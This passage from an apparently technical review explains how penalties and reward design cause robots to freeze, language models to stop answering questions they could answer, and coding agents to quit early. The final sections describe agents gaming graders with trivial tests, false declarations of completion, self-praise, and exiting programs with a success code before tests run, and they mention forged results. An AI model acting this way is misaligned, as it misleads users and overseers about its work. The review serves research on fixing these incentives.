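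People usually make room for someone coming the other way, but a program that predicts each person's path separately cannot take this into account. Trautman's solution predicts the paths of the robot and the people together, assuming they all cooperate to avoid collisions. The program can then choose a path that is blocked now but likely to clear as the robot approaches.

Trautman tested this in a Caltech cafeteria at busy times, over 488 runs. At densities approaching one person per square meter, the best version performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Freezing and unsafe behavior are related because a robot with no acceptable path may swerve instead of stopping. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

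The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that planners trained by reinforcement learning still often freeze in crowds. It describes some methods that predict where a robot is likely to get stuck, so that it can avoid the area, and others that weigh collision risk instead of treating it as a strict limit. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) adds that many learned planners still consider people in pairs, which may miss patterns such as queues and opposing streams of walkers. The robot in *HiCrowd* (2026) uses such patterns by following people who are going its way, which greatly reduced freezing in tests on recorded and synthetic crowds.

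Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested much denser crowds in simulation. They trained a robot among 11 to 16 people in a square 3 meters wide, then tested it with up to 21. Because a large collision penalty can itself cause freezing, they added potential-based shaping rewards that discourage the robot from getting too close to people before any collision happens and encourage it to move toward its goal. They reduced the weight of the penalty for closeness as more people gather around the robot, so that it doesn't outweigh progress.

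The table shows how often robots reached the goal without touching anyone. ORCA is a standard method that calculates collision-free velocities, and here it had exact information about everyone's position and speed. SARL is an earlier learned planner.

| Method | 11 people | 17 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | 96.2% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| Same policy without the shaping rewards | 95.8% | 92.6% | 79.6% |
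| ORCA | 95.2% | 87.8% | 74.8% |
| SARL | 47.0% | 28.0% | 9.8% |

ORCA froze more as the crowd grew, while the new policy was nearly motionless on less than 1% of steps. The shaping rewards explain only part of the new policy's success, since the version without them also did better than ORCA. The way the program described the crowd mattered more than the rewards, because success fell to 39% even with 11 people when the researchers stopped listing people in order of distance.

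The robot froze less but was still not safe. With 21 people present, it reached the goal in nearly every episode but touched someone in about one in eight. The simulated people followed fixed rules, so the results don't show how real pedestrians would react.

### Hiding from opponents

The do-nothing threshold also predicts that agents will hide in some multiplayer games. In Pommerman, for example, players place bombs to clear walls and eliminate opponents, but a bomb can also kill the player who placed it. A beginner may therefore do better by placing no bombs and staying out of the way.

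Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose also that an agent early in training wins 25% of its games and loses 60% when it uses bombs, for an average score of −0.35. If it hides instead, it wins 10%, because opponents sometimes blow themselves up, and loses 30%, for an average of −0.2. Hiding scores higher at this stage, but it gives the agent no practice with bombs.

Counting a draw as a loss reverses the order, so that using bombs scores −0.5 and hiding scores −0.8. Hiding might also work less well against stronger opponents, if they rarely kill themselves and can find a player in a corner. But if every player learns by playing against copies of itself, they may all hide and draw every game, and so never meet an opponent that would make hiding a worse choice.

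### When standing still is the right answer

If the penalty reflects the real harm of an accident, a robot whose risk of causing one is too high should stand still. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 points and injuring someone carries a penalty of 100,000. The robot should make the delivery only if its chance of injuring someone is below about 1 in 10,000. A prototype that can't meet that standard should not be moving among people, and lowering the penalty would get it moving without making it safer.

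The same penalty makes little sense at the start of training in a simulator, where accidents harm nobody. A designer could begin with a penalty low enough for a beginner to keep trying and raise it as the accident rate falls. For the task worth 10 points, the penalty could start below 23 when the robot has accidents on 30% of its attempts, and approach 990 once the rate falls to 1%. He et al. point out that many constrained algorithms enforce the safety limit before the agent has learned the task, which hinders exploration and lowers returns.

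Remedies for stalling can also discourage useful stops. Rudin and colleagues say that a walking robot must be free to slow down or stop in dangerous situations, but their stall penalty applies whatever the reason for stopping. A robot that waits for someone to cross its path loses points at every time step. The stall penalty in *Agile But Safe* doesn't apply to a robot that faces its goal, so that robot loses only the reward for speed while it waits for an obstacle to move.

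Trautman warns that arbitrary, highly evasive paths through a crowd can be dangerous, so a robot with no good path may do better to stop. But a robot that stops in a doorway blocks everyone behind it, and on a busy walkway people may collide while trying to get around it. The simplest form of the threshold assigns no penalty to inaction, so it would make the robot stop too often in these places. The designer should set W, the penalty for doing nothing, to include the harm that stopping causes.

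## Language models that stop answering when wrong answers are penalized

A robot that stands still gives up the reward for a task to avoid the penalty for an accident. A language model can do the same by replying "I don't know". Designers penalize wrong answers to stop models from making things up, but in several recent experiments the trained models declined to answer almost every question, including ones they could answer reliably.

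### The answering threshold

The standard three-way scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. (Here λ is a fixed penalty, not the self-adjusting multiplier used with cost limits.) If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. Researchers often call the result Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on recognition systems that can reject an input.

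| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering threshold | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |
| 100 | 99% | −19.2 |

Designers write the same scoring rule in several ways. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a threshold of 85% gives 0.15 points for a correct answer, −0.85 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Dividing all three scores by 0.15 gives 1, −5.67 and 0, which is the same rule. Adding a constant to all three also makes no difference, because each reply is a whole episode.

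*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, recommends penalizing wrong answers in the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing never lowers the score, so developers who want high scores have a reason to build models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

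The paper also proposes stating the threshold in the instructions for each question. If the penalty is unstated, the model that does best under a harsh penalty is more cautious than the one that does best under a lenient penalty. Stating the threshold could in principle allow a single model to do best under both.

This proposal was for tests, but other researchers have used the same rule as a training reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. The rule also doesn't ensure that training will find the best policy.

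### What happened on grade-school math

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each reply had to end with a number or "I don't know". Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right. The break-even penalty, at which answering everything scores the same as abstaining on everything, was therefore

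0.701/0.299 = 2.34

They trained separate copies of the model for 100 steps at four penalties and tested them on 500 new problems. The original model abstained on 2% of these.

| Penalty | Multiple of break-even | Answering threshold | Average score from answering, before training | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 0.53 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 0.14 | 3% |
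| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | −0.18 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | −2.10 | at least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. Eight successes don't prove that the original's chance of solving a problem was above the 90% threshold, since a model with an 85% chance would also succeed all eight times about 27% of the time. But many of these problems were probably well above the threshold, so although abstaining on everything scored better than answering everything, answering only the safest problems would have scored higher still. In this respect, the model resembles the agents in Jueng's grid that learned to fall into a pit when the goal was worth more.

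At the low penalties, the model made the opposite error and answered most problems on which its original success rate was below the threshold. Whether it answered depended largely on how well it did overall, and much less on its chances on that particular problem.

At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, answering lost points at first, but the model kept answering. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the problems it answered passed the required 75%, and answering began to gain points. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race, because training makes answers rarer while they lose points but also makes them more accurate. At the highest penalty, accuracy rose to 77% in one run and 80% in the other, well short of the required 90%, and answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80.

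Skipping hard problems doesn't explain most of the model's gain in accuracy. In one run at the lowest penalty, the model skipped hardly any problems, yet its accuracy rose from 71% to 79% by step 40. In the run at 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it learned to be somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the rest.

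The experiment included only one or two runs at each penalty, so the collapse could occur at any penalty between 2.93 and 9.38.

### How abstention spreads from hard questions to easy ones

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a mathematical account of why a model can stop answering even its easiest questions. One of their simulations uses two kinds of question in equal numbers. The model gets 90% of the easy ones right and 20% of the hard ones, and the penalty is 4.5. An answer to an easy question then gains an average of

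0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

points, and an answer to a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer every easy question and no hard ones. Training can instead go as follows:

1. The model starts out overconfident and answers about 88% of all questions.
2. Training makes answers to hard questions less likely, because they lose points.
3. The model decides whether to answer with parameters that all questions share, so the change also makes answers to easy questions less likely. The easy questions push the other way, but only with a force of 0.45 against 3.4. Averaged over both kinds, answering loses 1.48 points, so the shared tendency to answer falls.
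4. As answers become rare, the model gets less feedback on them, and the training signal from the easy questions fades too.

Training adjusts the model according to the reward gradient, which measures how much the expected score changes when the model's tendency to answer changes slightly. If the model answers a question with probability a, the gradient is proportional to a(1 − a). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the training signal fades quickly as answers become rare.

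Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It might seem that this would restore an original habit of answering. But its pull on the tendency to answer is

β × a(1 − a) × d

where β is the strength of the penalty and d is how far the tendency has moved, measured as the change in the logarithm of a/(1 − a). The pull contains the same fading factor as the reward gradient.

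The table shows both forces in a simplified version of the example, in which the model answers every question with the same probability. It uses β = 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues consider typical.

| Chance of answering | Push toward abstaining | Pull toward the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.156 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.369 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 0.01% | 0.00015 | 0.00006 |

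The pull is weaker than the push in every row, and by the last row both are close to zero. The model can therefore go on giving almost no answers for a very long time. A penalty that measured the divergence in the opposite direction would grow without limit as answers disappeared, so the model would keep giving some. Developers don't normally use that version.

A developer who tracks only the average training reward could easily miss the collapse, because the reward keeps improving. In the example, it rises from about −1.3 toward 0 as the model gives fewer wrong answers.

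*KARL* (2026) describes how sampling can lead to the same trap. Many training methods generate a group of replies to each question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Early in training, the replies to a hard question are often all wrong answers or abstentions, so only abstaining can be reinforced. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing from that group.

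Che and colleagues' proof requires three conditions:

- answering everything must lose points on average
- the questions must share the parameters that control answering, and the signal those parameters use to tell questions apart must stay within fixed limits
- abstaining must be a choice the model makes during training.

In the class of models analyzed, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. If the penalty in the example were 1 instead of 4.5, answering every question would gain 0.1 points on average, and the shared tendency to answer would not fall. If each question had its own separate parameter, the model would learn to answer easy questions and not hard ones.

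The first condition may often hold for difficult factual questions. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which at least 33 of more than 36 frontier models scored below zero when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1. A developer can avoid this condition by including more questions that the model can answer.

### How group normalization erases the penalty

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the most common training methods for language models, scores a group of replies to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score. The standard version then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. This division can cancel the penalty the designer chose.

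Consider a group of eight replies with seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The average score is −λ/8, so the wrong answer is 7λ/8 below it. The standard deviation is √7 × λ/8. Dividing one by the other gives

−(7λ/8)/(√7 × λ/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

Because λ cancels, a penalty of 100 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The lone answer gets +2.65 if it is correct, which is as much as it loses if it is wrong. The break-even accuracy is therefore 50%, regardless of the break-even point the designer intended.

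The cancellation is exact only when a group contains a single answer, so it matters most after answers have become rare. At a penalty of 4.5, for example, the threshold should be 82%. If 70% of the model's answers to a question are right, training discourages answering while answers are common but encourages it once they are rare. These effects balance when the model answers roughly once per group. The group size, which developers usually choose for other reasons, therefore determines how often the model answers such questions.

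Che and colleagues checked this by training a small control on top of a fixed language model to choose between answering and abstaining. Once answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 for wrong answers all had the same effect. They also proved that a popular fix, which replaces groups whose replies all have the same score with newly sampled ones, does not change the expected training update from the reward per reply generated.

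Normalization can distort a collapse, but a collapse can also happen without it. Bottman and Oblomkov subtracted the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, and their model still stopped answering at the highest penalty.

### Collapse and recovery in trained models

Che and colleagues tested their account on short factual questions, mixing easy and hard ones so that answering everything would lose points. Each reply began with a choice between starting an answer and ending the reply as a refusal, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples.

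Researchers tracked 500 easy questions not used in training. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 1 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of these questions right, so it had stopped answering questions it could usually answer correctly.

In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The model kept answering the easy questions, which identified that signal as the cause of the collapse. In the model that had collapsed, the reward gradient was zero, compared with 108 in the control at the same step, and the pull toward the original model had almost disappeared.

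In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps, stayed that way for about 6,000, and then recovered. By the end, its median probability of answering an easy question was back to 1, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still declined many of them. The theory predicts that a collapsed model will eventually recover, because it can slowly learn to separate easy questions from hard ones, but recovery can take an extremely long time. The smaller model had not recovered after 8,000 steps.

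The theory doesn't fully cover ordinary language models, which use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. Its proofs apply to a simplified decision rule with bounded inputs. The experiments show that a collapse can still happen, but only in one family of models, on questions chosen to cause it and with a forced choice at the start of each reply. Che and colleagues did not test models that can phrase a refusal freely.

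Other experiments with the same scoring rule show that a large penalty doesn't always cause collapse. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small model on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it gave wrong answers about 15% of the time. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 brought that below 2%. The models mostly abstained where they should have, declining to answer 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones.

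At a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 but fell back to 10% by step 300. At a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that a model recovers if its answers become accurate enough before it stops answering entirely, which could explain both outcomes.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a larger model on difficult mathematics problems. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 34% of them and cut its wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%. When trained without a penalty, it got about 89% of its answers right, which implies a break-even penalty of about 7.8. A penalty of 10 is 1.3 times that, close to the multiple at which the grade-school model also kept answering. The comparison is rough, because the 89% was measured after training and the model was probably less accurate before it.

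Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward r for abstaining, which puts the answering threshold at (1 + r)/2. They trained two models, Granite with 2 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 billion, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 68%.

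| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstentions jumped when the threshold rose above its accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above all four thresholds, and its abstentions rose more gradually. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the two models is far too large to be due to chance.

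### Models told about a penalty but not trained on it

Telling a model about a penalty does little to make it abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, told them they could abstain, and asked them to maximize their expected score. The stated penalty for a wrong answer was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose. With 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that abstains on every question gets 0.

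Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stated threshold. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is the *Nature* version of the original proposal. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored lower than a model that always abstains.

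Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot override training that rewarded any answer over none. Moon's experiments suggest more narrowly that the wording of a prompt can greatly change how often models abstain, but the threshold stated in it has almost no effect. Moon gave 12 versions of small open models a threshold of 75%, and they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, equivalent to raising the penalty from 1 to 9, changed abstention by less than 1 percentage point.

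The models' ignorance of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Two of the larger models scored 0.31 and 0.46, but they barely adjusted to the threshold when answering questions in the usual way.

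Training with a penalty for wrong answers changes a model's parameters, whether or not the prompt mentions the penalty. Stating a penalty in the prompt affects replies only if earlier training taught the model to use such numbers. Models can therefore ignore a stated penalty of 100 and still stop answering when trained with a penalty of 10.

Training a model to follow the penalty or threshold stated in the prompt has had limited success. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on a range of stated penalties, its abstentions rose only weakly with the penalty. A model that Moon trained on thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, an easier threshold it had not been trained on. At 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. Training on four thresholds gave a more sensible pattern,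 but adding the same sentence still made the model answer questions it had been declining.

### Adjusting the reward to the question or the model

Some remedies adjust the reward for abstaining on each question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates p̂, the share of attempted answers in each group that are correct, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the training signal for abstaining. This term is −0.5 when three out of four attempts are correct and +0.5 when only one in four is, so it directly counteracts the spread of abstention to easy questions.

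The adjustment doesn't change the threshold. With a penalty of 1, an answer is worth 2p̂ − 1 on average, so abstaining, which earns 1 − 2p̂, is better only when p̂ is below 50%, just as under the fixed rule. The adjustment strengthens the signal on either side of the threshold, but a designer who wants a threshold of 90% would need a different formula.

When Pan and colleagues put the adjustment into the reward, it shifted the group average and weakened the credit for rare correct answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points compared with the fixed rule. They therefore added it after normalization, which kept accuracy almost unchanged (72.6% against 72.7%). This version improved a combined measure of how well the model judged when to abstain, but on only 17 of 31 datasets and in a single training run. The method also needs at least one attempted answer to estimate p̂, so it can't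 help with questions on which the whole group abstains.

A simpler remedy is to keep the penalty below the model's break-even point, which was 2.34 for the grade-school model. None of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs below break-even collapsed, but a penalty that low can be too weak to teach a model when to abstain. The models in these runs learned to abstain on only 1% to 3% of problems, far fewer than they got wrong.

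The penalty can rise as the model improves. At 79% accuracy, the grade-school model's break-even penalty would be about 3.8. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a schedule like this on a different task, judging whether a statement follows from a set of rules. The model could take a guaranteed reward for an unproved claim or try for a larger one with a refutation that a program could check. On the harder version, models trained under the strict reward from the start gave the honest verdict in only 20% to 47% of cases by the end, compared with 78% to 82% for models that had first trained under a more generous reward.

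The schedule was not tested on abstention. It also can't raise the penalty beyond what the model's accuracy supports, so a model that is right 79% of the time would still be at risk of no longer answering under a penalty of 9.

Staged training can also begin by teaching the model to say "I don't know". This helps when a model almost never says it, because reinforcement learning can't reward a reply that never appears. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said it only 0.03% of the time before training, and Jha and colleagues found that the rate was zero after reinforcement learning alone. They then gave the model examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, before applying reinforcement learning.

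| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Random examples first | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| Examples based on the model's own mistakes first | 21% | 34% | 44% |

The random examples reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points but correct ones by 31. With 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the model trained without examples scores 0.32 per question, the one trained on random examples scores 0.09, and the one trained on examples based on its own mistakes scores −0.12. The examples based on mistakes should have been more informative, but about 60% of them were abstentions, and the model didn't recover from this during reinforcement learning. The reward for abstaining also differed between the first row and the other two, so the examples may not account for the whole difference.

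*KARL* first lets the model explore answers and only later trains it to abstain, so its accuracy has time to improve before abstaining becomes attractive.

### Reporting confidence and abstaining afterwards

Another remedy removes abstention from training altogether. In Che and colleagues' version, the model must answer every question and also report a probability c that its answer is right. The reward is

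αy + 1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how much correctness counts. The squared term penalizes inaccurate confidence. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, a report of 0.7 makes the last two terms worth 0.79 on average, while a report of 1 makes them worth 0.7 and a report of 0 makes them worth 0.3. Reporting the true probability is always best.

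The first term is necessary because without it, a model could earn more by giving worse answers. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while a model that gives an answer sure to be wrong and reports 0 earns 1. Che and colleagues set α to 2, which raises the first model's average reward to 1.39 and leaves the second's at 1. They show that when α is above 1, a more accurate answer earns a higher reward.

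After training, a separate rule withholds every answer whose reported confidence is below a threshold, so the designer can change the penalty for mistakes without retraining the model. Because the model answers every question during training, it keeps getting feedback on easy questions even if most of its answers to hard ones are wrong.

On the same mixture of questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had stopped answering, this method raised the share it answered from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the questions, with an accuracy of 94%, in a single run. For both models, the researchers used a small trained component to read confidence from the model's internal activity. They did not test whether a model can report its confidence in words.

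Other groups have had less success training models to state their confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their fixed-penalty models with one trained to state its confidence in words. Both kinds did equally well when wrong answers carried no penalty, but the fixed-penalty models scored higher whenever there was a penalty, especially a large one. When Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to state its confidence, two of three versions reported 29% confidence for almost every answer. The same training worked better on a Qwen model of similar size.

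Moon also tested a threshold without training the model further. A program prompted the model to assess whether its own answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld any answer whose probability fell below the threshold. As the threshold rose from 50% to 75% and then 90%, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% and then 4%. Models that were only given the option to say "I abstain" answered 7% to 9% at all three thresholds. The external threshold scored clearly higher at 50%, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of.

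The conversion also has to be calibrated on questions similar to those it is used on. When Moon calibrated it on general trivia and applied it to a set with many questions about obscure people and places, the program overestimated the models' accuracy. At a threshold of 75%, it let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than a model that never answers.

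## Language models that give up or stop early on long tasks

A model that replies "I don't know" ends its episode before doing any work. A model that works as an agent can also stop partway through a task. It works in turns, and in each turn it writes some text, calls a tool to edit a file or run a program, and reads the result. The episode ends when the model declares the task done or reaches a limit on turns or text.

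A model may score well by stopping early if the grader accepts unfinished work, if the program exits before its tests can fail, or if every extra turn lowers the reward. It may also stop because it estimates that it is near its token limit. Training experiments have measured the effects of length penalties, but most of the other evidence comes from developers' observations.

### Work that only looks finished

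*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (Fu, July 2026) described this pattern after Fu had trained and tested large agents. Given a coding task, an agent would reason about which tests the graders were likely to run, write a couple of easy tests, and declare the task done once they passed. It left unusual inputs untested and the real requirement unmet. On office tasks, agents handed back barely acceptable work after very few steps. Forcing the agent to keep going in a loop helped a lot, as did training it on better examples.

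This is practical experience rather than a controlled experiment. In Fu's explanation, the model guesses how its work will be graded, expects a shallow check, and treats the task as finished once the work passes that check. Fu does not call this reward hacking, because the agent exploits no loophole in the grader. It is still specification gaming under Krakovna and colleagues' broad definition, because the work passes the check without doing what the user wanted.

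The figures Fu cites from other studies only weakly support the explanation. In an OpenAI training run that rewarded only capability, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, which coding tasks resemble more closely. A model might consider its grader without saying so in writing, but these figures can't show that. Fu's explanation is plausible, but the cause is unclear, as Fu acknowledges.

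Fu describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which the incentive is much plainer. An agent wrote its own tests before writing the code, and it learned to write tests that were correct but covered almost nothing, such as checking that an empty list gives an empty list. A function that always returns an empty list passes that test. The code passed all the agent's own tests but did very badly on separate ones.

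A reward that records only success or failure does little to correct an agent that stops too soon. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) compares two failed attempts by an agent that operates a graphical interface. Both went wrong at the same point, but one stopped there, after four steps, while the other took two more useless steps. Both scored zero, so the agent can't learn from the reward which mistake it made.

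*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the difference matters more. A user asks an agent to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other alarms. One attempt reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete, while another moves the wake-up alarm and turns off one of the other two, but both again score zero.

The proposed remedy is to run the task's acceptance checks after every turn and reward the turn for any increase in the share that pass. An attempt's total score is 1 for success plus half the share of checks passed at the end. A failed attempt that passes half the checks scores 0.25 and a successful one scores 1.5, so partial work never scores higher than finishing. This is potential-based shaping without Grześ's rule of setting the final potential to zero, because the final state is meant to affect the total score.

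A model with 4 billion parameters completed 66.3% of 168 tasks in simulated phone and web apps after ordinary GRPO training and 71.5% with the new method, averaged over three runs. Adding the final progress to the total score without crediting individual turns gave 65.4%, no better than GRPO. The study measured completion rather than how often agents quit, so some of the gain may come from better work by agents that would not have stopped early.

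Another remedy is to let something other than the agent decide when the work is done. An engineer at Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and built a system with a planner, a generator and a separate evaluator. The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and failed any stage that fell below a fixed standard, which for one stage included 27 criteria.

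A single agent, given a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games, produced an application whose games did not respond to the controls. From the same request, the three-part system produced one with playable games, at more than 20 times the cost. The system also had a planner that wrote a much more ambitious specification, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. Early versions of the evaluator would identify real problems, then decide they were minor and approve the work. Its grades became reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions.

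Fu reports that early stopping tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable. Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes a different experience in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). He says that earlier models investigating software failures would "confidently claim the first plausible thing they discover and then stop", which he attributes to training that made them answer no matter what, whereas Claude Fable 5 worked overnight for eight hours and made real progress. His account is a customer's story on the model developer's own site, and neither he nor Fu gives a rate of early stopping that could resolve the disagreement.

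### Programs that exit before their tests run

A coding agent can also cut short the program that tests its work. Some graders run the agent's code together with the tests and check only the program's exit code. If the agent's code ends the program early with the exit code for success, the grader records a pass even though the tests never ran. Fu lists early exits among the textbook forms of reward hacking, which are well studied and relatively easy to catch by monitoring what agents do.

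Suppose an honest solution has a 40% chance of passing the tests and earning 1 point, while an exit always earns the point. The exit has the higher expected reward, whatever the model's reasoning, and keeps that advantage unless honest solutions always pass. More programming practice therefore won't remove the incentive, though we can't tell from the grading rule alone how often models find the exit.

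The grader can remove the incentive to exit early by requiring a result for each test and counting a missing result as a failure. An early exit then scores 0, and the honest attempt scores 0.4. The grader also has to produce those results outside the agent's control, or the agent could learn to forge them.

### Penalties on length and turns

Long attempts are slow and expensive, so developers often penalize them. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point and each turn loses 0.02. An agent that needs n more turns and has a probability p of finishing gains p − 0.02n on average by continuing. Continuing therefore raises its expected score only if p is above 20% when ten turns remain, or above 80% when 40 remain. An agent with an even chance of finishing in 40 turns loses 0.3 points on average by trying, so it scores higher by quitting, as the wolf did by running into a rock.

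*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports a comparison run that applied a continuous length penalty to an agent that judges computer code. The median attempt shrank from 10 turns to 7, and from 17,200 tokens (words or parts of words) to 12,900. The success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%, a small loss in one run, but in the direction the calculation predicts.

Discounting can have a similar effect without any explicit penalty. Suppose a quick attempt takes five turns and succeeds half the time, while a careful one takes 25 turns and succeeds 90% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, the quick attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.95⁴ = 0.41 at the start and the careful one 0.9 × 0.95²⁴ = 0.26. Discounting therefore favors the quick attempt here, but it doesn't favor giving up, because quitting with nothing still scores zero.

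Ma, Zhu and colleagues found that discounting future rewards at each turn shortened attempts and reduced success on hard tasks. Their method did better without discounting at all three model sizes. They also blame discounting for the poor results of GiGPO, an earlier method that they gave the same progress rewards. With GiGPO at its default discount factor of 0.95, their largest model completed 57% of the standard tasks, compared with 75% with GRPO. On a harder set that included unfamiliar apps, the figures were 41% and 67%.

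Attempts can also get shorter on average because agents are improving rather than giving up. *My FAULT* (2026) notes that this happens when agents find shorter routes to success, or complete tasks on which they used to run out of steps. In its experiments with simulated household tasks, one variant of the training method produced shorter attempts than the full method for much of the final stretch of training, and the paper warns that shorter attempts don't necessarily mean more success. Developers have to look at length and success together, preferably on hard tasks alone.

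Length limits can also shorten answers more than the reward requires. *DLER* (2025) describes training that cut off replies at 4,000 tokens. A correct reply of 3,900 tokens satisfied that limit as well as one of 1,000, yet the average settled at about 2,000, so the model, like the agents in Jueng's grid, stopped short of what its reward allowed. On hard questions, all 16 sampled replies often scored zero, which taught the model nothing, so it adapted to the questions it could already answer briefly. With a better balance of questions during training, the model used more of the available length under the same limit.

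If training keeps penalizing length, a model may stop reasoning altogether. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this in a system that generates queries for users. A plain length penalty rewards a model equally for being brief when a request is clear and for ignoring the input and guessing a common query. Under a fixed penalty, the visible reasoning disappeared faster than the model could learn to base its queries on the input. Rewarding an exact target length would be no better, because the model could reach it by repeating itself.

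*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns of a similar problem, in which a strong penalty on tool calls early in training may teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. A low cap on calls doesn't solve this, because it cuts off hard tasks that need many calls. The paper infers the effect of early penalties from how training works and does not measure it.

A common repair is to penalize length only when the attempt succeeds. *FrogNano* (2026) gives a coding agent a full reward of 1 for a correct solution of up to N tokens. A longer correct solution of n tokens earns

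1 − α ln(n/N)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With N at 20,000 and α at 0.2, a correct solution of 40,000 tokens earns 0.86 and one of 80,000 earns 0.72. A failed attempt loses nothing for its length, so the agent can't gain by failing sooner. A solution that is correct but runs into a limit on length, turns or time earns 0.5, which keeps some reward for work that nearly fit.

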